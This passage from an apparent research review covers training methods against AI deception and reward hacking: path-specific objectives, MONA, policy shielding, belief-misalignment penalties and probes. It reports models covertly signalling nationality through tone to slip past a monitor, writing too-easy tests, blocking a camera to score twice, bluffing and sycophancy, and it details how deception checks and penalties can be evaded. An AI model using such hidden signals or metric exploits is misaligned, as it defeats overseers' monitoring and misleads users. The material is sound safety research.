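The choice of baseline also determines whose preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at that point endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. If training judges every later conversation by those initial preferences, the chatbot will encourage the patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them. A baseline that nobody updates has the same problem.

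Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives among those that judge each step by the preferences a person would have had without the AI. Such objectives allow for natural preference change, but give up on the AI helping people improve their preferences beyond that. They can also lead the AI to cause the kind of preference change they are supposed to ignore. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he lives as a poet he will dislike that life. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition, so an objective based on those preferences favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. The objective doesn't reward his change of heart, which is a side effect of serving the preferences he used to have.

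### Why experiments usually cannot measure the effect

To calculate the objective for a real user, we would need to know how the same person would behave in two situations that can't both happen. For example, spending more time on the site leads to more clicks, which the objective should count, but it also changes the user's later opinions, and the objective should ignore the effects of that change. The calculation therefore needs the time the user would spend after seeing today's page to determine the clicks, and the time they would spend after seeing the default page to determine the opinions.

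Showing different pages to different users doesn't solve this, because it measures the average response to each page but not how the same person's responses to different pages are related. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the action affects a variable that leads to the outcome by one path that counts toward the effect and another that does not. Delicate states generally create such a variable when the agent acts over several time steps, but the problem does not arise with a single step.

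In a simulation, a program can restart the same user with the same random inputs and run both versions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that simulated environments can satisfy a further assumption called counterfactual independence. This means, roughly, that the chance factors behind a person's reaction to one page are unrelated to those behind their other reactions to a different page. A programmer can build this into simulated users, but real users may not satisfy it. An experiment that shows each person only one page cannot check whether they do.

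### The barging game

The first of two experiments in the 2022 paper is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. The short path earns 10, but a person blocks it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short path.

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as the delicate state, with a fixed baseline. It values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so barging does not help and it takes the long path.

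Farquhar and colleagues also scored both agents on a corrected reward, not used in training, that subtracts 11 for barging. The method is for cases where nobody can write the correct penalty, though in a game this simple a designer could add it.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Reward with barging penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
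| Path-specific, with a 10 percent chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last row shows how the agent differs from one that merely avoids the short path. When the agent occasionally barges by accident, the person's current position becomes the river. The fixed baseline then puts them there too, so the agent takes the short path. The agent responds to changes in the person's position but never causes one as a means to an end.

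### The recommender simulation

The other experiment uses a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose articles for a sample of users and get a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so the simulation samples their type more often. Users also become more interested in the types of article they see. Each network learns from its own recommendations, and copies of the best networks replace the worst every ten steps.

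This selection rewards networks for what has happened to their users over time. Without correction, it encourages predictable users to visit more often and to develop even more predictable tastes. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they considered it fair for a recommender to win loyalty by serving people well. They then recalculated the selection scores with preferences set to one of three baselines. The fixed baseline used the users' initial preferences, and the policy baseline used the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grows slightly stronger at every step.

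Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences as intended. They slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. The recommendations stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

But preferences still drifted. They drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because people in this simulation grow to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender increases the drift by repeatedly showing people the same topics, even without an incentive to change their tastes. A rival method from the 2020 work, which moves the networks between groups of users, at first seemed to reduce drift because it slowed learning. It eventually made the networks more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

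### Why safety needs stability

The simulation breaks the stability assumption on purpose, but real cases are easy to think of. Farquhar and colleagues suppose that the content a user finds most interesting, given what they already think, also happens to radicalize them. A recommender with no incentive to radicalize anyone would still show that content. In the two-day example above, if the polarizing page had earned 7 clicks today instead of 5, it would have won under the path-specific objective as well, by 13 to 12.

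A single example of ordinary behaviour that does harm shows that a state is unstable, but there is no comparable way to show that a state is stable. If someone can deliberately exploit a state, some policy can harm it, so the question is whether an agent pursuing other goals is likely to end up with such a policy. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as an empirical question of degree. They think stability is more plausible for things that can be isolated, such as the code that calculates a reward, or that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. However, a recommender that reaches a user every day for years seems harder to withstand than most of the pressures those preferences have faced.

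The designer also has to draw the causal graph, observe beliefs well enough to model them, and decide which influences the training should not reward. Treating preferences as delicate and loyalty as acceptable to influence was a moral judgement, and someone who worries about compulsive use of social media might judge differently.

### Cutting the path to the target

Sahbane and colleagues apply the method to deception by protecting the target's decision. They delete the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's, draw the target's decision from a fixed distribution, and train the signaller in the reduced game.

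Training the signaller as though the target's decision were already settled makes it honest in the war game. The choice of baseline makes no difference, because a weak signaller earns 1 more by retreating than by defending whether or not the target attacks. The test for intention in the previous section also held the target's decision fixed, and this training removes the reason to bluff that the test is meant to detect.

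The signaller would learn to bluff again if it were trained further in the full game, without the cut, because bluffing is still rewarded there.

The war game suits the method because the signaller has a reason to prefer one action to the other even if nobody observes it. Sahbane and colleagues built a second game in which the signaller has no such reason. A number X is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and the target bets on its value. The signaller sees X and sends the target one of the three numbers. It earns some utility when the target bets correctly. But when another variable Y equals 1, which happens one time in ten, it earns more if the target bets on the next number up (counting 0 as the number after 2). The target never sees X or Y.

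The signaller can always report X, or it can report X except when Y equals 1, when it reports the next number up. The target does best to follow the report under either policy, because even the deceptive signaller is right nine times in ten. Once training stops rewarding the signaller for influencing the target, its reports no longer affect its utility. Every policy is optimal, so the signaller learns nothing and the target has to guess.

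| Signaller's reports | Target's chance of betting correctly |
|---|---|
| Always X | 1 |
| X, except when Y = 1 | 0.9 |
| No information about X (arrow cut) | 1/3 |

The target does much better with a signaller that deceives it one time in ten than with one that has no incentive to tell it anything. The cut also doesn't rule out the deceptive policy, which is as good as any other in the reduced game, so training gives the signaller no reason to adopt or avoid it.

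Many uses of language models look more like the betting game than the war game. The house seller is rewarded only if the buyer decides to come, and an assistant that learns from user ratings is rewarded only through what users think of its answers. If training ignored every effect that runs through the person, the model would have little or nothing to learn from.

In Ward and colleagues' SmartVault example, the AI's reward does not depend on the human's guess, so deleting the arrow to that guess leaves the AI's objective unchanged. The AI still gives unintelligible coordinates, and the human still guesses. In terms of delicate states, the human's belief is unstable because the AI's ordinary pursuit of its reward is enough to leave the human misinformed.

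### Myopic training with an overseer's approval

A later method cuts a different path. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focus on hacks that take several steps, where an early action pays off only because of what the agent does later. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action only with

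immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same causal diagrams to prove that an ordinary agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has one only on its present reward and approval. They also tested MONA on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones, even though both methods used the same feedback.

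In the other language task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the summary's tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh, and the monitor penalized almost nothing. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its performance.

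The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals that a monitor misses, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused them. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign and rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

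MONA's main limit for deception is that it does not prevent hacks that take only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they already believe because they will rate the answer highly. They also acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. A weak signaller's bluff in the war game is a single action with an immediate payoff, so MONA would not discourage it unless the approval penalized it. MONA is better suited to preventing an agent from building trust over several conversations to exploit it later.

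Myopia can prevent some kinds of influence and encourage others. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at 100, so a myopic agent leaves his views alone, and only an AI that looks at least three steps ahead gains by changing them. But a myopic agent serves clickbait, which gets clicks at once and loses the user's trust later, while a more far-sighted agent would not. MONA's overseer could correct for this only if it foresaw the loss of trust.

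The approval must also not depend on actual outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model decided on the loan, and the quality of its decision served as approval for the summary. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, and the frozen copy acted on it. Asking people to predict outcomes carries some of the same risk if their predictions are too accurate. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market. If the traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high score, the overseer rewards the hidden signal without knowing about it.

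A practical overseer would probably be another trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried this in the third MONA environment, a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score twice. In the original team's released results, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time. The MONA agent, whose approval was calculated from a policy known to be good, never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

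Heath replaced that approval with the output of two learned classifiers, which estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating. The best version never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. These agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so most of them had probably learned very little. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a well-trained agent would find ways to exploit a learned overseer.

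### Keeping evidence and blocking pressure

The betting game went wrong because the cut removed honest information along with deception. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) attempt a more selective cut inside language models, but they address the opposite problem, in which users pressure a model into changing its answer. The model should change its answer when the user supplies good evidence, but not when the user merely insists.

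Yang and Yeung's test questions state how reliable each source is, so the same disagreement from a user can count as evidence in one version and only as pressure in another. Under pressure alone, the model Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 77 percent of the time. Yang and Yeung ran the model on the actual prompt and on a copy with the pressure removed and the evidence kept. They then steered the model's internal state in the actual run toward its state in the copy, at the late layers where it settles on an answer. With this steering, the model scored 1.00 on a test of 300 cases, both for resisting pressure and for responding to evidence.

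Cruder interventions resembled the cut in the betting game. Training the model only to resist pressure worked even on kinds of pressure it had not seen, but its score for responding to evidence fell to 0.01. A version of the new method without the second run scored 0.73 for resisting pressure and 0.97 for responding to evidence.

This approach avoids the identification problem because a developer can run the same model twice, with and without the pressure. Protecting a user from a model in the same way would require knowing what that user would have decided after hearing the model's evidence without its pressure. It would also require separating the evidence from the pressure in the model's text. Yang and Yeung found this easy when the pressure was a separate piece of text they could delete, but they warn that it gets harder when the same words convey both.

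## Shielding: rejecting policies that fail a deception check

In the betting game, cutting the path from the signaller to the target removed the useful reports along with the lies. Shielding keeps that path and the reward that comes through it, but stops the agent from adopting behaviour that fails a safety check. Researchers first developed shielding for robots and other controllers, where the danger is a crash.

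*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding to reinforcement learning, two years after Bloem and others had proposed it for ordinary control systems. In one example, an agent learns when to open the inflow valve of a hot water tank to save energy. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay as it is for three seconds after each switch. The designers don't know how energy use depends on the water level, so the agent learns that by trial and error. They do know that an open valve lets in up to two litres a second and that sometimes nothing flows out. If the agent opened the valve at 94 litres, the tank could be full before the valve was allowed to close, so the shield blocks opening it above 93 litres.

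A program computes such a shield by treating the task as a game between the agent and its environment. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards, whatever the model allows the environment to do. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's unsafe choices with safe ones. In a simulated driving task, the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded car never crashed.

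Shields now work on much larger problems than they used to, though these are still small by the standards of modern AI. According to the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the best methods handle environments with billions of states, about as many as 30 yes-or-no variables can produce. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a method that scales better than earlier ones with strict guarantees, provided the designer knows the dynamics that matter for safety. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) reports that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. It introduces software that removes much of the programming work, but users must still build the model of the environment, and the software can handle only small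 state spaces.

### Checking a whole policy

Sahbane and colleagues use a shield during training to keep a signaller from learning to deceive. The shield checks whole policies instead of single actions. This suits the behavioural definition of deception, because a single action doesn't show what the signaller believes or intends. When a weak signaller in the war game defends, we can tell whether it believes it is strong only by checking what it would have done if it were strong.

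The designer supplies the game, the target's policy, a reference policy known to be safe, and a proposition φ that the target might falsely believe. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Make the reference policy the signaller's current policy.
2. Take a setting of the game and let the signaller act in it under the current policy.
3. Calculate the optimal policy for the signaller, given the target's policy.
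4. Run the deception check on this new policy, using the current policy as the alternative in the test for intention.
5. If the new policy passes, make it the current policy. If it fails, keep the old one.
6. Return to step 2 with the next setting.

Taken literally, step 3 would give the shield few policies to check in the war game, because the optimal policy there is always to defend. If the check rejected that policy every time, the signaller would end training with the policy it started with. In Sahbane and colleagues' looser description of the program itself, the signaller plays several games with random settings and policies, and replaces the reference policy with any safe policy that performs better. The program must therefore also consider suboptimal policies.

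The deception check tests the three conditions for deception in each setting. The policy fails if all three hold in even one setting.

### Choosing the proposition

The check tests for false beliefs only about the proposition it is given. Choosing that proposition is easy in the war game, because the only thing worth lying about is whether the signaller is strong. It is already harder in the betting game, where one time in ten the signaller gains by reporting the number after X.

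Suppose the designer tests only the proposition "X is 0". A signaller that lies whenever lying increases its reward will fail, because it sometimes reports 0 when X is 2. But a signaller that lies when X is 0 or 1 and tells the truth when X is 2 will pass, because the target never falsely believes that X is 0. This policy also gets more reward than honesty, so a shield that searched all the policies would select it, and the signaller would deceive the target in one game out of fifteen. To rule out lies about X, the designer has to run the check for all three values.

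A proposition can be any yes-or-no statement about the variables, so the number of candidates grows very fast. X and the variable that makes lying profitable have six combinations of values, which give 64 distinct propositions. If the house in the earlier example has five features, each present or absent, there are 32 possible houses and more than four billion distinct propositions. Most would never affect a buyer's decision, but the designer has to work out which ones could.

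### Results in the two games

Sahbane and colleagues trained the signaller in both games without any safeguard, with the path-specific method and with the shield.

| Training | War game: deceptive? | War game: performance | Betting game: deceptive? | Betting game: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Yes | Optimal | Yes | Optimal |
| Path-specific objective | No | Best honest policy | No | Below the best honest policy |
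| Shielding | No | Best honest policy | No | Best honest policy |

The two methods differ only in the betting game, where the path-specific agent learns nothing. The shielded agent still has an incentive to report accurately, because the shield removes only the policies that fail the deception check.

This shows that the check can separate honest from deceptive influence when the whole game is specified. It is weak evidence about anything larger. Each game lasts one step, and Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that the best policies are easy to find by hand. The signaller in the war game has only four deterministic policies. The paper does not report which safe policy each run started from. If it was the best honest policy, the shield produced that result by keeping the policy it started with.

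The target does not learn either. Sahbane and colleagues fix its policy on the grounds that the signaller seldom gains by deceiving, so the target does best to keep trusting it. That holds in the war game because nine in ten signallers are strong. If only four in ten were strong, a target facing a signaller that always defends would do better to attack. A check that assumed a trusting target would then be testing for beliefs the target no longer held.

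### How the reference policy changes the verdict

An ordinary shield often has an obvious safe action to fall back on, such as braking. The equivalent for a signaller is less obvious. In the war game, one candidate is to always retreat. The target then always attacks, so it never falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The earlier test for intention held the target's decision at "no attack" and compared the bluff with the honest policy. The table repeats the calculation for other reference policies. Always defending earns 2.9, so the bluff counts as intentional only if holding the target's decision fixed raises what the reference policy earns from below 2.9 to at least 2.9.

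| Reference policy | Expected utility | Expected utility with the target held at no attack | Is the bluff intentional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2.8 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Always retreat | 0.1 | 2.1 | No |
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 | No |

Compared with always retreating, bluffing both prevents an attack and lets a strong signaller take the action it prefers. Preventing the attack is therefore not a sufficient reason on its own to bluff, so the bluff passes the check and becomes the new reference policy. The shield never returns to honesty, because honesty earns less.

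The result also depends on the order of the search. If the signaller finds the honest policy before the bluff, the honest policy becomes the reference and the shield rejects the bluff. But if step 3 does return the optimal policy, the signaller finds the bluff first.

The last row of the table covers a designer who starts from a deceptive policy by mistake. An outcome can be the reason for preferring one policy to another only if the preferred policy is better. No policy is better than itself, so a policy compared with itself never counts as intentional, and the check would pass the bluff that the designer wrongly thought was safe.

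Ward and colleagues' full definition of intention avoids these mistakes if the designer compares the policy with a broad enough set of alternatives. An outcome counts as intended if the test succeeds for any one of them. If the set includes the honest policy, the bluff fails the deception check wherever the search began. But the set can be large. The signaller in the betting game has 729 policies, and any of them could serve as an alternative to any other. Ward and colleagues also say that checking every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible in practice.

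Changing the reference also weakens a guarantee that ordinary shields offer. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a learning algorithm that converges without a shield still converges with one, as long as the shield's restrictions don't change. In the deception algorithm, the restrictions can change every time a new policy passes. Sahbane and colleagues say they don't know whether their method converges to good safe policies in general.

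For a language model, a safe starting policy would be a model known not to deceive. A model that refuses every request might qualify, but almost any useful model would improve on it for many reasons at once, as with the signaller that always retreats. A helpful model known to be honest would be a better reference, but that is what the training is supposed to produce.

### When the model of the game is wrong

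Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees always depend on its model of the world. A shield can keep a drone away from any place the model marks as a collision, but it can't make sure the drone's camera recognizes a building.

A deception check also needs a model of the target, including what the target knows. Suppose the designer of the war game wrongly assumes that the target can see the signaller's type. An agent can't hold a false belief about something it observes, so under this model no policy deceives the target about the type, and every policy passes the check. If the signaller then trains against a target that can't see its type, it will learn to bluff, and the shield won't reject the bluffing policy.

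Some newer shields statistically estimate the unknown part of the environment. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) argues that their guarantees then depend on assumptions that are nearly impossible to check by experiment. This problem seems at least as serious for a model of a person, because the belief test depends on what that person would have done if they had learned something they never did.

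### The cost of checking every setting

Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of settings. The number of policies grows faster, because a policy specifies an action for everything the signaller might observe. The last row below is for a hypothetical seller who knows which of the five features a house has and can send one of three messages.

| Game | Settings | Signaller's policies |
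|---|---|---|
| War game | 2 | 4 |
| Betting game | 6 | 729 |
| House with five features, three messages | 32 | About 1.9 million billion |

With 20 features instead of five, there would be just over a million settings, and with 40, about a trillion. A language model draws each word partly at random, and those draws are also part of the setting. If the model had only two plausible words at each of 100 positions, it could produce about 10³⁰ different replies to a single prompt.

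Finding the better policy can be as hard as checking it. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) prove that, for games of this kind, it is NP^PP-complete to decide whether an agent has a policy that earns more than a given amount when the other agents' policies are fixed. This means that no known method solves every case efficiently. The problem gets easier when the agent makes few decisions and the diagram's structure is simple enough to make its probabilities easy to calculate, but a long conversation meets neither condition.

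Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of settings instead of all of them, which would catch common deception quickly. The bluff in the war game deceives the target one time in ten, so a sample of ten games would miss it about 35 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 would almost never miss it. But if a policy deceives in one setting out of a thousand, the designer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. Sampling would therefore be least likely to catch an agent that deceives only on rare, valuable occasions.

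With sampling, the designer can at best conclude that deception is probably rare. Setting a limit on how often it may happen is also a problem, at least for shields that watch an agent act. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no such shield can both keep the probability of harm below a limit and allow every policy that respects the limit.

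Their proof uses an agent that ends up in one of two situations with equal probability. In each, it can do something safe or something harmful, and the limit on harm is 50 percent. A policy that is harmful only in the first situation meets the limit, and so does one that is harmful only in the second. A shield that allows both policies must allow the harmful action in both situations, because its decisions depend only on the current situation. It therefore also allows a policy that does harm every time.

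The check by Sahbane and colleagues avoids this problem because it examines what a policy does in all the settings together. A developer who monitored a deployed model one conversation at a time and tolerated a small rate of deception would have the problem.

### What "complete and sound" means

Sahbane and colleagues call their check "complete and sound" because it tests every possible setting, meaning that it rejects every deceptive policy and no others. This description is reasonable for the two games, but it takes for granted the definition of deception, the model of the game, the proposition and the policy used for comparison.

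If the designer leaves out the proposition "X is 1" or models the target's knowledge incorrectly, the check can pass a policy that is deceptive by the definition. A longer list of propositions or a better model would correct these detection errors. Even with a perfect model and every proposition on the list, the check would still pass the SmartVault AI, which unintentionally leaves the human uncertain, and a seller who frightened the buyer into coming without causing a false belief.

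## Penalties for measured deception in language-model training

To use a shield, the designer has to write down the whole game, including what each player would do if it learned something new. Nobody can do that for an open-ended conversation. A developer who wants to penalize deception in a language model therefore replaces the definition with a procedure that measures deception in a finished dialogue and returns a number, which training can subtract from the reward.

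Abdulhai and colleagues make deception measurable by fixing in advance what a seller can deceive a buyer about. In their house-showing task, a list φ of five ones and zeros records the truth about the house's size, garage, neighbourhood, basement and backyard. One language model plays the seller, who knows the list, and another plays the buyer, who doesn't know it and isn't told to be suspicious. Further calls to a language model then score the dialogue.

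### Scoring words and scoring beliefs

Three of their five measures are based only on the seller's words. The falsehood count is the share of the seller's utterances that a judge model labels false. The deception count is the share it labels deceptive, and the deception rating is the average deceptiveness score, from 1 to 5, that it gives the utterances.

The other two measures follow the buyer's beliefs. Before the seller's first utterance and after each one, a language model estimates which features the buyer thinks the house has. This gives a list b in the same form as φ. Write |b − b′| for the number of features on which two lists differ, and n for the number of utterances the seller makes. Deceptive regret is the average change in the buyer's beliefs per utterance:

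deceptive regret = (1/n) × (|b₁ − b₀| + |b₂ − b₁| + … + |bₙ − bₙ₋₁|).

This counts a correction as heavily as a lie. Belief misalignment, which Abdulhai and colleagues introduce, instead compares the buyer's beliefs with the truth:

belief misalignment = (1/n) × (|φ − bₙ| − |φ − b₀|).

The score is positive if the buyer ends up with more false beliefs than he started with, and negative if he ends up with fewer.

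One of their sample dialogues shows how belief misalignment and deceptive regret can differ. The house is big and quiet and has a backyard, but it has no garage or basement. The buyer initially believes it has all five features. An honest seller corrects him in three replies, so his errors fall from two to zero and belief misalignment is −2/3. Over those replies, his estimated beliefs change on two features, then three, then one. Deceptive regret is therefore 2, which is high for this task and makes the honest seller look deceptive.

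To compare the measures with human judgement, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. A quarter of the dialogues came from the house-showing task. The rest came from tasks in which a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two agents divide a set of items.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Deception rating | 0.584 |
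| Falsehood count | 0.609 |
| Deception count | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |

Sixty dialogues are too few to establish that belief misalignment is better than deceptive regret. If the dialogues are independent, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87.

Belief misalignment has an advantage over counting falsehoods because it can register a dialogue that misleads without a false statement. In another sample dialogue, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the sales agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel" without answering. The deception count is zero, but the customer wrongly concludes that the laptop has a touchscreen.

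Belief misalignment keeps only one condition of the causal-game definition, that the target believes something false. It does not test whether the seller intended the buyer's decision, and it relies on the task's design to ensure that the seller knows the truth. Belief also means something different here, because a language model guesses what the buyer thinks and nobody checks how he would have acted with better information. A false belief can therefore raise the score even if it does not affect the buyer's decision, whereas the causal-game definition excludes such beliefs. The SmartVault AI would score zero if its unintelligible coordinates left the human's beliefs unchanged.

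### Training the seller

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to play the seller on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested it on 2,400 others. Their best result came from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has a model write its own replies and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The table also includes KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad, and plain imitation of example dialogues. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

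| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | 0.52 ± 0.21 | 0.42 ± 0.09 |
| Llama instruction-tuned model | 0.53 ± 0.21 | 0.49 ± 0.15 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.44 ± 0.22 |
| KTO, for task reward and low deception | 0.41 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.20 |
| PPO, for low deception | 0.40 ± 0.26 | 0.11 ± 0.21 |

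PPO reduced belief misalignment to 0.11, 77.6 percent below the instruction-tuned model. Task reward was 0.40 instead of 0.53, about a quarter lower. Abdulhai and colleagues say that task performance did not suffer significantly. The standard deviations are wide enough for individual rewards to overlap heavily, but the average rewards could still differ reliably over 2,400 tests.

It is hard to say how much of that loss the penalty caused. KTO also ended at 0.40 when it trained for task reward alone, so something other than the penalty may have lowered the reward. Imitating filtered dialogues roughly halved belief misalignment without lowering task reward. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a reward that combines task success with a deception penalty, but they label the best run as minimizing deception only. If the label is accurate, that run doesn't show how a seller behaves when it is also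 trying to get the buyer to come.

The reported 77.6 percent reduction in deception is also hard to interpret. Scores for the house-showing task mostly lay between −1 and 0.5 before Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling was linear over that range, a seller who didn't change the buyer's beliefs at all would score 0.67. The instruction-tuned model's score of 0.49 would then mean that its buyers, on average, already ended up closer to the truth. On that reading, training produced a seller that corrects more errors per utterance, which is a good result but not a 77.6 percent reduction in deception.

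Some other scores raise doubts about the measure. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 0.68 in the house-showing task with an ordinary prompt, 0.75 when told to be honest and 0.47 when told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that safety training overrode the instruction to lie and that the model overcorrected when told to be honest. Errors in estimating the buyer's beliefs could also explain the pattern.

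The sellers were trained only on the house-showing task, with a trusting simulated buyer and the same five features throughout. Results from one task may not carry over to another. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, the instruction-tuned one scored higher than the base model in the house-showing task but much lower in the nutrition task (0.13 versus 0.44).

### Cheap lies under the formula

Three weaknesses follow from the formula for belief misalignment, but Abdulhai and colleagues do not report that their trained sellers exploited them.

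The formula gives every feature the same weight, so the truth about minor features can offset a lie about a major one. Suppose the buyer cares only about a backyard. He correctly believes that the house doesn't have one, but wrongly believes that it has no garage and no basement. In four utterances, the seller truthfully tells him about the garage and the basement and falsely tells him that there is a backyard. He began with two errors and ends with one, so the score is

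(1 − 2) / 4 = −0.25.

The seller's negative score earns it a bonus, even though it deceived the buyer about the only thing he cared about. It would have earned a larger bonus, with a score of −0.5, by not mentioning the backyard. Lying about the backyard reduces the bonus by 0.25, the same as lying about the basement would, but only the lie about the backyard gets the buyer to the showing.

Dividing by the number of utterances also reduces the penalty for a lie in a longer dialogue. Suppose the buyer starts with five correct beliefs and the seller falsely persuades him that there is a backyard. If the seller gets a reward of 1 when the buyer visits, the penalty weight λ must grow with the length of the conversation for the penalty to outweigh that reward.

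| Seller's utterances | Score for one lie | λ needed to make the lie unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | More than 2 |
| 5 | 0.2 | More than 5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | More than 10 |

A seller could therefore reduce the penalty by adding eight harmless remarks about the weather. A seller whose buyers end up better informed would instead benefit from keeping the dialogue short, because that makes the bonus for correcting errors larger. A developer could avoid both problems by weighting the features by their importance to the buyer and not dividing by the dialogue's length.

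The formula also subtracts the buyer's initial errors, so it does not penalize the seller for leaving one uncorrected. Abdulhai and colleagues say that belief misalignment detects an omission in a dialogue about a charity. The charity worker never mentions that the charity has not yet helped 100 children, and the dialogue scores 0.25. But in the beliefs the researchers list, the donor already thought the charity had helped 100 children before the worker's first message.

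The whole score comes from two other changes in the donor's estimated beliefs. By the end of the dialogue, the model that estimates them concludes that he believes the charity has high administrative costs, which the worker never mentioned. It also concludes that he no longer believes in a planned community kitchen, which the worker had described at length. Both estimates look like mistakes. People might well agree that the dialogue is deceptive, but the score seems to be high for the wrong reason, and a seller trained on such scores would learn partly from noise.

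### Reading the penalty from inside a network

A developer can also look for signs of deception in a neural network's internal activity, usually with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the network's internal values. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used one to penalize sycophancy, which in their experiment meant adjusting praise to suit the user's opinion.

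They put the probe inside a reward model, a network that predicts which replies people will prefer, and scored each reply as

R − λ × S,

where R is the ordinary reward and S is the probe's sycophancy score. They chose λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward did across replies to the same prompt.

To test the score, researchers asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, in requests that included a positive opinion from the user, a negative one or none. The model wrote up to 32 replies to each request, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion with the ordinary reward, but less with the penalty.

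Choosing the best of 32 replies tests the probe only weakly, because the language model does not change. Training can make the model more likely to write replies that were previously rare, including ones that the probe scores wrongly.

### What happens when the detector misses some lies

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each containing a prompt with some facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, the prompt includes the fact that an app recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply is that nothing has. A reply counts as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the context, a narrow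 definition that leaves little doubt about which replies are lies.

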